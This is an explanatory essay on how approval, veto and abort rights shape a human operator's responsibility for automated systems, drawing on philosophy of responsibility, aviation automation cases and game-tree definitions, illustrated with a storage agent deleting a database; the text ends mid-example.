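# Approval, Veto and Abort Authority and the Responsibility of Human Operators

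## What it means to approve, veto or stop a machine's action

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by at least one person, who usually has some authority over what the system does. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it roughly this way in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. The operator is the person who supervises the system while it runs. Operators supervise factory robots, delivery drones, missile batteries and, more recently, software agents that write code or send e-mails for their users. Their authority over any single action takes three basic forms: approving it, vetoing it or stopping it.

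When an operator has an approval right, the machine can't act until the operator agrees. For example, a banking app may hold a transfer until the account holder confirms it. If she doesn't respond, the money stays in her account. Engineers also call this arrangement confirmation, or management by consent.

With a veto right, the system announces an action and carries it out unless the operator refuses within a period called the veto window. For example, a laptop may announce that it will restart in ten minutes unless someone clicks "postpone". This arrangement is a form of management by exception.

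An abort right gives the operator less control than approval or veto because the operator can stop an action only after it has begun. The red button at the foot of an escalator, for example, stops a machine that is already moving without anyone's approval. Much depends on the point of no return, the moment after which stopping no longer prevents the harm in question. Someone who presses the button after a shoe has gone into the comb plate may limit the injury but can't prevent it.

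Approval and veto can look almost identical on a screen (a message and two buttons), but they differ in their default on silence, meaning what the system does if the operator doesn't answer. If the operator is away, an approval right blocks every action and a veto right lets every action through. Neither default is safe in general. For example, if a fire sprinkler needed approval, a building could burn before anyone responded. Engineers have finer scales, known as levels of automation, but the three rights of approval, veto and abort are enough to begin with.

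Reversal, by contrast, means undoing the effects of an action after it is complete, as when a user restores a deleted file from the recycle bin. Sterz and colleagues also list the reversal of faulty decisions separately from intervention during execution. The difference matters because the harm lasts until the action is reversed, and because many effects cannot be reversed at all, as when the wrong person has read a confidential e-mail.

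### Four meanings of "responsible"

When something goes wrong under one of these arrangements, people who ask whether the operator was responsible often mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a drunken sea captain, an example Karin Boxer analyzes in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, meaning that he had a duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. The courts found him legally responsible for criminal negligence and for the loss of life and property. He is also morally responsible for the deaths, meaning that he deserves blame for them. The captain always maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible, which is a valid use of the word in the causal sense because a cause doesn't need a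 mind.

Hart's own list also has four senses of responsibility, but he divides them differently. He groups moral and legal responsibility together as liability and adds capacity, the sense in which doctors judged the captain responsible for his actions despite rumours that he was insane. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds at the core of Hart's work the idea that people are responsible for their actions when they can both understand the considerations that bear on what they do and direct their own behaviour. Most operators have both capacities when they arrive at work, but the job may not let them use either one.

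Different senses of "responsible" can apply to different parties in the same accident. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a worker's foot while one operator is watching twelve robots on a wall of screens. The robot caused the injury, the operator had a duty to watch it, and a court might make the employer pay. These facts don't settle whether the operator deserves blame, and it is an easy mistake to infer that the injury is her fault because it was her job to watch the robot. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (van Inwagen, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a man who may be responsible for his daughter's education, meaning that he has a duty to provide it, and may also be responsible for her poor education, meaning that it is his fault.

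The central question for anyone who designs an operator's role, or judges an operator after an accident, is when others can fairly hold the operator accountable for an outcome. This is a question about blame, which overlaps only partly with legal responsibility. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their account of moral responsibility as a blueprint for the law.

### Could the operator have done otherwise?

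The excuse "I had no choice" relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he or she could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in debates about free will usually took this for granted until about fifty years ago. Harry Frankfurt named the principle in order to attack it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which later users of the principle sometimes overlook.

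In Frankfurt's counterexample, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will use threats, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain to make sure that Jones decides on it and does it. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt argues that Black's readiness to intervene removed Jones's alternatives but played no part in explaining what he did, so it cannot excuse him. He proposed a weaker principle instead, that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

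Cases like Frankfurt's can arise with ordinary machines. Frankfurt remarked that a machine could take Black's place, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driving-school car with dual controls. The learner steers right, as the instructor wants, but if she had steered any other way, he would have turned the car right himself. Automated systems often have silent backups like this, so it does not help much here to limit the principle to ordinary circumstances, as some philosophers do. Suppose an operator sees that an action will injure someone and approves it out of spite, unaware that the software would have overridden a refusal. It would be odd to excuse her for approving the action on the grounds that she could not have stopped it.

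But is the *injury* her fault? Van Inwagen's reply to Frankfurt turns on outcomes, and it suits the design of roles better than any other in this debate. It has three steps:

1. If an outcome is someone's fault, there is something that person should have done and did not do.
2. If a person who is choosing between A and B should do A, then "you should do A" is the right answer when that person asks for advice.
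3. "You should do A" is the right answer only if the person is able to do A.

It follows that an outcome is someone's fault only if that person was able, at some point, to act differently. Van Inwagen tests the argument on the case of Henry, who has promised to feed a friend's cat but goes to Camp David instead, leaving the cat to starve. If a neurosurgeon would have reversed any decision by Henry to stay at home, then "stay at home and feed the cat" is no longer good advice, even though she never has to act, because Henry cannot follow it. Frankfurt's kind of example therefore does not refute the third step, and the argument does not rely on the version of the principle of alternative possibilities that Frankfurt attacked.

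Fischer (1998) raises a serious objection to this reply in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, where he answers an earlier version of van Inwagen's position. He describes two assassins who know nothing of each other and shoot the mayor at the same instant. Either bullet would have killed him, and neither man could have stopped the other. If responsibility for an outcome requires the ability to prevent it, then nobody is responsible for the mayor's being dead, which Fischer finds highly implausible. Two supervisors are in the same position if they both approve a dangerous action that needed only one approval.

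Fischer concedes that he has no conclusive argument, and the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both discuss a man who was supposed to take serum by boat to a plague-stricken village but gets drunk and misses the boat. The boat then hits a rock and sinks, so the villagers would have died anyway. Fischer accepts that the man is not responsible for the deaths, because nothing he did with his body would have changed the result. A stop button with a cut cable is a case of this kind. So is an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Bob watches a robbery and cannot be bothered to phone the police, unaware that every telephone in the city is dead. Bob may be to blame for not trying, but he does not seem to be to blame for the fact that no call went through.

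The remaining dispute is about the narrower class of cases in which a second person or a standby mechanism makes the harm inevitable without affecting the operator's own conduct. Designers can mostly avoid taking sides by building systems in which nothing overrides an operator's refusal. The argument from advice also implies that a job description must tell operators to do only what they are able to do. An operator who is blamed may ask what she should have done instead, and if nobody can name an option she had, the blame looks misplaced.

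The words "at some point" in van Inwagen's conclusion matter because they cover choices made before the failure itself. He describes an ambulance driver who hears "778 Dowling Street", repeats it aloud, and speeds to 78 Downing Street while the patient dies. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that he could not have remembered an unfamiliar address. He could not have done better while driving, but he had taken the drug voluntarily and knew how it affected him. An operator who mutes the alarms at the start of a shift and misses a warning at the end of it has no better excuse than the driver.

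### Preventive ability and its four conditions

An operator's responsibility for a harm depends on whether she could have prevented it, not merely on whether she could have acted differently. She could always have done something else, but it might not have changed the outcome. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) illustrates the idea with a grandfather in California whom police arrested after a four-year-old accidentally shot another child. He did nothing that forced the death, but people blame him because he could have prevented it by locking the gun away. Logicians have since built formal definitions of responsibility on this idea.

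Preventive ability means having a course of action that would keep a given harm from happening, whatever others do. An operator who would need luck or other people's goodwill to prevent the harm does not have this ability. For example, if either of two supervisors can approve an action, one supervisor's refusal prevents it only if the other also refuses.

An operator has preventive ability with respect to a harm only if four conditions hold:

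1. There is a permitted move. The rules and the software allow the operator to refuse, stop or change the action.
2. The move works. Making it really does keep the harm from happening.
3. The operator has enough knowledge to see that the move is called for and which move it is.
4. The operator has enough time to notice, decide and act before the point of no return.

In an imaginary waterworks, a program adjusts the chlorine dose, and the night operator may veto any change within twenty seconds. The manual grants the veto, so the first condition holds. But the "refuse" button might only write a line in a log that has no effect on the pump. Or the button might work, but the screen shows "dose change 14" and no quantity. Or the screen might show the quantity, but judging it requires a four-minute phone call to the laboratory. The operator has the same right in all three cases, but she could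 not have been relied on to prevent a poisoning in any of them.

This is why a right on paper may meet only the first condition. A manual, contract or statute can give permission, but the other three conditions depend on cables, displays, staffing and the speed of the process. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for moves that only seem to influence a system, and their examples are malfunctioning stop buttons and workplaces that disregard the human's actions by default. They also point out that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that an override available for only a split second may be impossible to press.

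The knowledge condition is easy to underrate because it is so easy to see afterwards which action would have worked. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates this with drawn straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob cannot tell them apart, and Bob pulls one. He could have pulled the other, so in a weak sense he could have avoided the result. But nobody would blame him, because he had no way of knowing which straw to choose.

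Sterz and colleagues also list four conditions, but theirs describe an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two overlap with the conditions above. The other two concern the person, who may be exhausted, too bored to pay attention, or unwilling to do the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the list to interface design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions from overseeing badly, though motivating work might make good intentions more likely. The definition of preventive ability deliberately leaves out willingness, because an operator who could have stopped the harm but did not care to deserves blame.

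Operators' own sense of responsibility is an unreliable guide to any of this. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen listed six actions and a support system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving each group six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. Those with only one action left felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. So far this fits the second condition, because the single-option group was allowed to refuse but could not save the drone by refusing.

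In the final situation, the experimenters made every action lead to a crash, so no participant could have saved the drone. Afterwards, the people with several options still reported more responsibility than the people with one. This may be partly because they had also made more avoidable mistakes in the first nine rounds. Even so, Faas and colleagues worry that designers will be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and the worry seems justified. A few extra buttons that do nothing might leave an operator feeling responsible for a harm she could not have prevented.

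## Recording who may do what, and until when

To judge whether an operator could have prevented a harm, an assessor first needs to know what the operator was allowed to do and how long they had to do it. A table can record this, with one row for each type of action the system can take.

A system may need more than one row, because people rarely delegate everything on the same terms. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes a drone that must take off, fly to a target and photograph it. Its supervisor might insist on approving the takeoff plan, leave the route entirely to the software and accept only recommendations about the photographs. The terms can also depend on the size of an action. A human assistant might be allowed to spend up to $100 without asking, or up to $5,000, so an agent that makes payments may need separate rows for small and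 large ones.

The columns answer six questions:

- Who can start the action?
- Who can block it, and by what move?
- What is the default on silence?
- How long is the veto window, if there is one?
- When is the point of no return? The answer depends on which harm the assessor has in mind.
- Is reversal possible? If so, the entry should say who can do it and what it would fail to restore.

### A software agent that wants to delete a database

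Suppose a company uses a software agent to manage its storage. The agent finds a customer database that nobody seems to have opened for months and selects it for deletion. In fact, the sales team still needs it. One operator oversees the agent, and the company is considering three arrangements:

- Approval: nothing runs until the operator accepts.
- Veto: the agent announces the deletion, which runs after 60 seconds unless the operator refuses.
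- Abort: the deletion starts at once and removes records evenly over 40 seconds, and the operator can stop it at any moment.

Each arrangement gives the operator only one right. Under approval or veto, she cannot stop a deletion once it has begun. A full assessment would have rows for many types of action, but the rows here compare three ways of handling the same one.

| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who can block it | Default on silence | Veto window | Point of no return | Reversal |
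|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The operator, after the agent proposes it | The operator | The database stays | None: the request waits | When the operator accepts | Untested |
| Veto | The agent | The operator, by refusing in time | The database goes | 60 seconds | 60 seconds after the announcement | Untested |
| Abort | The agent | Nobody: the operator can only cut it short | The database goes | None | For any loss, the start; for total loss, 40 seconds later | Untested |

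The abort row needs two points of no return because the database loses another 2.5 percent of its original records every second. An operator who takes ten seconds to press "stop" loses a quarter of the database. If the sales team could manage with half the records, the point of no return for its work would be 20 seconds after the start.

If the operator is on the phone when the agent's message appears and looks up after 30 seconds, no records have been lost under approval or veto, and under veto she still has 30 seconds to refuse. Under abort, three quarters of the records are gone. If the call lasts 90 seconds, the database survives only under approval.

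The last column reads "untested" because the company has backups but nobody has tried to restore this database from one. That is a better entry than "yes", which people tend to write when they know a backup exists.

### The ten levels of automation

Many engineers would describe the three arrangements with a number instead. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Their original table ran to three pages, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out, and later authors usually condense it to something like this:

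1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts on its own and must tell the human afterwards.
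8. The computer acts and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the human only if its own program calls for that.
10. The computer decides and does everything, without regard to the human.

Level 5 gives the human the right to approve an action the computer has already picked, so she can block a bad proposal but may never see a better one. At level 3, she would at least see a few options.

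Level 6 gives the human a right to veto. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action, while the condensed wording allows only a limited time. Neither version specifies how long, so veto windows of one second and one day can both count as level 6.

Level 7 requires the computer to report what it has done, but the definition doesn't mention stopping it. The abort arrangement for the database fits best at this level, and so does an agent that deletes everything and then sends an e-mail about it, because the scale has no separate level for an abort right. Miller proposes a different scale with seven kinds of authority, but his "override" category covers both veto and abort, because it applies whether or not the machine has to wait for an agreed period before proceeding. He warns that the human may not be able to intervene in time.

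*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refines the scale by distinguishing four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The database agent reads the access logs, infers that nobody uses the database, selects deletion and deletes. An approval right puts the operator between the last two functions, but the agent has already done the first two without her. If the logs leave out the sales team's visits, the request to delete the database as unused will look reasonable to her.

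Aviation has its own terms for the same choice. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA guide by Billings (1991), uses "management by consent" for automation that pursues its goals on its own but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. Billings gives the example of the Airbus A320, which doesn't begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under "management by exception", the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. This is broader than a veto right, because the automation might not announce its next step or wait for an answer.

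These labels can also be applied too broadly. Billings remarks that one could describe even yaw damping, the automatic correction of an aircraft's side-to-side swings, as management by consent, because pilots of older airplanes can switch it off. The column recording what happens if the operator doesn't respond rules out that description, since the damper keeps working if the pilot does nothing.

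### Objections to levels, and a defense

Miller objects that Sheridan's levels describe how much authority a machine has but give little detail about what the machine and the human are each doing. Level 5 could describe a drone that requests approval to take off or a word processor that requests approval to correct a comma. The operator could receive two requests a day or two hundred, which are very different jobs.

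The scale also doesn't cover who is responsible for the outcome. A system is at level 6 whether its operator has an hour to refuse or no realistic chance to, so the level alone doesn't show that she is to blame. Her responsibility also doesn't automatically fall as the machine's authority rises. An employer can move a system from level 5 to level 7 overnight without changing the operator's job description.

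In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning criticize a more ambitious use of levels, predicting how well people will perform. They reexamine a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments, only four of which used participants other than students. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was strongly negative in one of those four, perfectly positive in another and zero in the other two. It was also zero in Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. They also cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which reported that several airlines wrote policies around rigid levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked on a single scale.

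Jamieson and Skraaning's paper answers David Kaber, an engineer who defends levels of automation while admitting that the experimental results are inconsistent. By their account, Kaber argues that levels are useful, that more detailed versions might predict better, and that designers shouldn't discard the idea before they have a replacement. He also points out that the car industry has adopted a six-level taxonomy of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

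The critics seem to be right about prediction in complex work, though four or five experiments can't rule out that some version of the scale will succeed. But Johnson and colleagues note that the levels originally described a space of design options, and the levels still work well enough for that purpose. For example, it is useful to ask at the start of a project whether people want level 5 or level 6.

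The level number is not enough on its own, because many changes that matter to the operator don't change it. If the company cuts the veto window for the database from 60 seconds to two, the arrangement is still at level 6. If it lets a second operator approve deletions, the arrangement is still at level 5, but the first operator can no longer block a deletion by refusing. The table would show both changes. But neither the table nor the levels show how many requests an operator receives or how hard they are to judge, so an assessor has to find that out separately.

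### Authority on paper and in practice

A complete table can still be wrong, for example if its author copied it from a manual. Manuals describe formal authority, meaning what the rules permit the operator to do, which may differ from effective authority, meaning what she can actually bring about. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes three ways machines limit pilots' authority, all of which can make effective authority differ from formal authority.

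The most obvious way to limit a pilot's authority is physical lockout, where the pilot can't override the machine. Many aircraft with electronic flight controls, for example, prevent pilots from flying too fast or overstressing the airframe. Such limits vary in strictness. Billings explains that A320 pilots can't exceed certain angles in normal operation without switching off parts of the flight control computers, whereas MD-11 pilots can override the automatic protection by applying more force to the controls. He concludes that hard limits put the designers in ultimate command.

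Complexity can have a similar effect without blocking any control. Olson cites a study of a computerized flight-planning aid that sometimes did not account for where dangerous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They could reject any of them, but the aid's reasoning was too complex for them to check.

The third obstacle is difficult reprogramming. In a 1998 study by Olson and Nadine Sarter of pilots of highly automated aircraft, more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. Billings had already called reprogramming flight computers cumbersome and observed that pilots often found it easier to drop to a simpler mode, which could remove some of the automation's protection. The 75 percent figure suggests that an assessor who checks only for an "off" switch will miss most of these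 problems, though it covers only those that pilots reported and doesn't show which kind is the most dangerous.

Lockout and confusion both contributed to a crash at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. According to Olson, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 accidentally engaged go-around mode during the approach, which makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The autopilot used the pitch trim system to raise the nose, while the pilots tried to continue the landing by pushing it down with the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. The A300's design at the time didn't let them override the autopilot by pushing against it, and go-around mode also prevented them from trimming the nose down. The pilots needed to disengage the autopilot, but they couldn't work out what was opposing them. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

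In the column for who can block a go-around, a useful entry would have read "the pilots, by disengaging the autopilot; pushing on the controls does not work". An entry written in haste might have said only "the pilots", which leaves out the danger that a pilot is likely to try pushing on the controls first. The pilots could have blocked the go-around by disengaging the autopilot, but they didn't know that the situation called for it.

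Olson calls it a "responsibility-authority double bind" when someone is responsible for a system but lacks the authority to take all the necessary control actions. The captain of an airliner is legally and morally responsible for the safety of the flight even when the software can overrule him. Olson points out that such a pilot must foresee conflicts with the machine, because he may be unable to intervene once they begin, but that nobody can foresee them all.

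The database operator's "refuse" button could be as useless as the one at the waterworks if the deletion is already in a queue on another server. The company can test for this by announcing the deletion of a dummy database, pressing "refuse" and checking a minute later whether the data are still there. If they are gone, the table should record both the veto described in the manual and the result of the trial, and anyone judging the operator should rely on the trial.

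## Testing whether the operator could have prevented the outcome

Whether an operator could have prevented a particular harm can depend on what other people and machines do before or after she acts, so pressing "refuse" on a dummy database tests only whether that button works. Logicians account for these other actions by drawing a tree of every choice anyone could have made and working backwards from the possible endings.

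The test builds on preventive ability, meaning that someone is responsible for an outcome if it happened and they could have prevented it. Naumov and Tao defined blame this way in 2018 for situations in which everyone acts once, at the same time. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defined responsibility for events with several steps, where it is enough to have been able to prevent the outcome at some point. The paper focuses mainly on groups. In its example, a king dies after four community leaders each drop a pill into his wine. Two of the pills are poison, and two are an antidote that is deadly in large doses. No leader could have saved him alone, but some pairs could have.

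*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) states similar definitions using game trees. The version in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) suits operators best because it deals with single agents who act in turn and adds a second kind of responsibility that the others leave out.

### Drawing the choices as a tree

A game tree is a diagram of everything that could happen. It begins at the root, where an agent chooses between branches. Each branch leads either to another choice or to an outcome, which ends that path. An agent is anyone or anything that makes a choice, so software can be one, but this doesn't imply that it deserves blame. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest that for now the legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should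 probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

Shi's main example is the real case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison without parole for killing 17-year-old Kim Nees. Thirty years later his attorney petitioned for executive clemency. Under the rules at the time, a state board considered the petition first, and its denial was final. If it recommended clemency, the Governor could grant or refuse it.

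```
Board
├─ denies → Beach stays in prison
└─ recommends → Governor
                ├─ refuses → Beach stays in prison
                └─ grants → Beach goes free
```

A strategy is a plan for what an agent does at every point where it may have to act. The Governor has two strategies, "grant if the Board recommends" and "refuse if the Board recommends". He has a strategy even if the Board denies the petition and he never gets to use it.

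### Working backwards from the end

Suppose an assessor wants to find the points from which the Governor could have guaranteed that Beach went free. There are three rules:

1. Mark every outcome in which Beach goes free.
2. Where the Governor chooses, mark the point if at least one branch leads to something marked.
3. Where anyone else chooses, mark the point only if every branch leads to something marked.

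Rule 3 is strict because a guarantee must hold whatever the others do. In Beach's case, rule 1 marks the one outcome in which he goes free. Rule 2 marks the Governor's point because the Governor can grant clemency. Rule 3 leaves the root unmarked because the Board may deny the petition. So the Governor could guarantee Beach's freedom, but only after the Board had recommended it.

Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. Shi writes *win*ₐ(X) for the set of marked points, where *a* is the agent and X is the set of outcomes that the agent wants to force. Repeating the procedure for both agents and both results gives this:

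| Result | When the Board can guarantee it | When the Governor can guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Beach stays in prison | At the start, by denying the petition | At the start and after a recommendation, by refusing if the choice reaches him |
| Beach goes free | Never, while anyone still has a choice to make | Only after the Board recommends clemency |

The same sets define preventive ability exactly. An operator can prevent a harm at a given point if that point is in her set for the outcomes without the harm. This test covers whether she has a permitted move and whether the move works. It assumes that she knows everything that has happened so far and has time to act.

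### Two kinds of responsibility

An agent *a* is counterfactually responsible for a result at a given outcome if two things are true:

- The result holds at that outcome.
- At some point on the path from the root to that outcome, *a* could have guaranteed the opposite.

The word "guaranteed" makes this definition lenient in some cases. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, describe a medical adviser whose patient has a 60 percent chance of dying without treatment. Three available treatments would lower the risk to 55, 30 and 10 percent respectively. If the adviser picks the worst treatment and the patient dies, the adviser isn't counterfactually responsible, because no treatment was certain to work. Gladyshev and colleagues think it reasonable to blame the adviser anyway, and they seem to be right. Under the same definition, an operator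 who never pressed a stop button wouldn't be counterfactually responsible if the button had a one in a thousand chance of failing.

The definition can also be harsh. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. In their model, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver couldn't have prevented the collision. The uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so he alone is counterfactually responsible, though few people would blame a driver for stopping at a yellow light. An assessor who finds that someone could have prevented an outcome still has to ask whether they should have.

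A different problem arises when the Board denies the petition. The Board couldn't have guaranteed Beach's freedom, because the Governor might have refused, so it isn't counterfactually responsible for his staying in prison. Yet its denial kept him there. In such cases, philosophers say that the Board *saw to it* that he stayed in prison. Shi considers two existing definitions of this idea and rejects both.

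Under one approach, an agent sees to a result if it commits at the start to a strategy that guarantees the result. But if the Board denies the petition, nobody else can tell what the Governor planned to do. Even if he had privately decided to refuse, holding him responsible for a plan he never acted on would amount to accusing him of what Shi calls "thoughtcrime".

The other looks at who removed the last possibility of a different result. Shi's counterexample is a doctor who leaves a dying patient unattended for six days and then gives a treatment certain to work. The treatment removes the last possibility of death, but the doctor can hardly take credit for ensuring that the patient lived, since the patient could have died at any time in those six days.

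Shi's own definition combines the removal of the last possibility with an ability that lasts throughout. An agent *a* is responsible for seeing to a result at a given outcome if:

- At every point on the path to that outcome, *a* could guarantee the result.
- One of *a*'s own choices on that path removed the last possibility of the result's not happening.

The doctor fails the first requirement, because for six days the patient's survival was partly a matter of luck. The Governor fails the second if the Board denies the petition, because he made no choice. Only one choice on any path can remove the last possibility of a different result, so at most one agent can see to a result, but several can be counterfactually responsible for it.

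Applied to Beach's case, the two definitions give these answers:

| Outcome | Counterfactually responsible | Saw to it |
|---|---|---|
| The Board denies the petition and Beach stays in prison | Nobody | The Board |
| The Board recommends clemency, the Governor refuses and Beach stays in prison | The Governor | The Governor |
| The Board recommends clemency, the Governor grants it and Beach goes free | The Board and the Governor | Nobody |

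If the Governor refuses clemency, he is responsible in both ways, because he could have freed Beach and could have kept him in prison from beginning to end. The Board is responsible in neither way, because it never had the power to free Beach and it gave up its power to keep him in prison when it recommended clemency.

If Beach goes free, the Board and the Governor are both counterfactually responsible, because either could have prevented it. Whether that calls for praise or blame depends on whether Beach was guilty. Although the Governor signed the order, he didn't see to it that Beach went free, because he couldn't have guaranteed that at the start, when the Board could still deny the petition.

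### Why the order of decisions matters

Suppose the Board favors clemency and the Governor opposes it. If the Board goes first, it recommends clemency, the Governor refuses, and he is counterfactually responsible for Beach's staying in prison. If the Governor goes first, his refusal ends the matter, but he isn't counterfactually responsible, because the Board could still have said no if he had supported clemency. The people, their opinions and the result are the same in both cases, but only in the first had the Board already agreed when the Governor chose.

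So an organization can remove someone's counterfactual responsibility for a refusal just by asking for that person's decision earlier, which is a good reason not to rely on counterfactual responsibility alone. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a death row prisoner who needs the support of both a board and a governor to avoid execution. A DNA test proves the prisoner innocent after the execution. If the first to decide says no, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the death, whether the board or the governor goes first. This is a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no single agent is responsible under the definition in use. Shi's second definition closes the gap, because whoever said no first saw to the execution.

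The idea of seeing to a result also helps explain the cases of Fischer's two assassins and the two supervisors who both approve a dangerous action that needed only one approval. If the supervisors decide in turn, their tree has the same shape as Beach's, with the dangerous action in place of prison. The supervisor who approves first saw to the action, although she couldn't have prevented it alone.

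*Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2021) gives a simpler definition of seeing to a result for people who act at the same moment. An agent sees to a result if her action makes it unavoidable and another action would not have. In the paper's firing squad example, no member could have saved the prisoner by holding fire, so none is counterfactually responsible, but each one who aims and shoots sees to the death. The same is true of the assassins, which gives Fischer a precise sense in which both men are responsible for the mayor's death. Van Inwagen could still reply that seeing to an unavoidable outcome isn't enough for blame, so the definition doesn't settle his dispute with Fischer.

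### The database as three trees

The three arrangements at the company with the database that looked unused can be drawn as trees in the same way. The deleting agent is labelled "Software" in the trees to avoid confusion.

```
APPROVAL
Software
├─ doesn't propose the deletion → database stays
└─ proposes it → Operator
                 ├─ declines or doesn't answer → database stays
                 └─ accepts → database goes

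VETO
Software
├─ doesn't announce the deletion → database stays
└─ announces it → Operator
                  ├─ refuses → database stays
                  └─ doesn't answer → database goes

ABORT
Software
├─ doesn't start the deletion → all records stay
└─ starts it → Operator, after 10 seconds
               ├─ presses "stop" → a quarter of the records go
               └─ doesn't press it → all records go
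```

The trees for approval and veto have the same shape, and the backward procedure gives the same result for both. The operator's point has a branch on which the database stays, so rule 2 marks it. At the root, where the software chooses, both branches now lead to something marked, so rule 3 marks the root too. The operator can therefore guarantee from the start that the database stays. If the database is lost, she is counterfactually responsible under either arrangement, and so is the software, which could have left the database alone. Neither saw to the loss, because neither could have brought it about without the other.

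The operator has the same power whether she has to click to save the database or click to delete it, as long as she knows what is happening and always gets to make her choice. This is because silence is one of her possible actions in these trees. The result may be surprising, given how much depends on what happens by default when she stays silent.

The equality between veto and approval disappears if the operator might not get to choose, for example because messages sometimes fail to arrive. Baier and colleagues assign such events to an extra player called Nature, and an assessor can add a point where Nature moves just before the operator does. Under veto, the database is lost if the message is, so the root is no longer marked and the operator can't guarantee at the start that the database will survive. She still can under approval, because a lost message leaves the database in place. Hidden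 information and short veto windows can also make the two rights differ, but they require a more demanding test.

Under abort authority, whether the operator can prevent the harm depends on which harm the assessor considers. If the harm is the loss of any records, she can't prevent it, because some are lost whichever option she chooses. Only the software could have prevented that loss, and by starting the deletion it saw to it that records were lost. If the harm is the loss of more than half the records, which would stop the sales team from working, she can prevent it by pressing "stop" after ten seconds. If she doesn't, she is counterfactually responsible.

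If the operator's first chance to stop comes after 30 seconds, that is ten seconds past the point of no return for the sales team's work, so she can't prevent that harm. An abort right lets her prevent it only if she can use the right before that point. If she has several chances to stop, the tree needs a decision point for each, and one early enough chance is sufficient for her to be able to prevent the harm.

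The harm should be defined broadly enough that moving the damage elsewhere doesn't count as preventing it. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe three factories that stand between three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of its two neighboring lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, a factory next to it could have prevented the harm by dumping into its other lake and endangering the fish there. Mohsen and Naumov therefore count the death of fish in *any* lake as the harm. Similarly, if the operator could have saved the sales database only by pointing the software at the payroll, an assessor should count damage to either one as the harm.

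A right called a veto also doesn't always let its holder prevent the outcome. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) model the US presidential veto as a tree in which Congress can pass a bill, the President can veto it, and Congress can override the veto. Working backwards through the tree shows that the President can't guarantee at any point that a bill will fail, so he isn't counterfactually responsible for a law if Congress overrides his veto. By contrast, the English King had an absolute veto over bills from the assemblies of Maryland, Rhode Island and Connecticut. When one of those bills became law, the King and the assembly that had passed it were both counterfactually responsible.

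An operator whose software may go ahead after a refusal has the President's kind of veto, which gives her no preventive ability.

### When the machine never proposes the action

Some harms happen because a machine does nothing. Suppose a company is about to retire a server and somebody needs to copy its files first. The software can propose a copy, which the operator must approve, but she can't start one herself. The software never proposes one, and the files are lost.

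```
Software
├─ doesn't propose a copy → files lost
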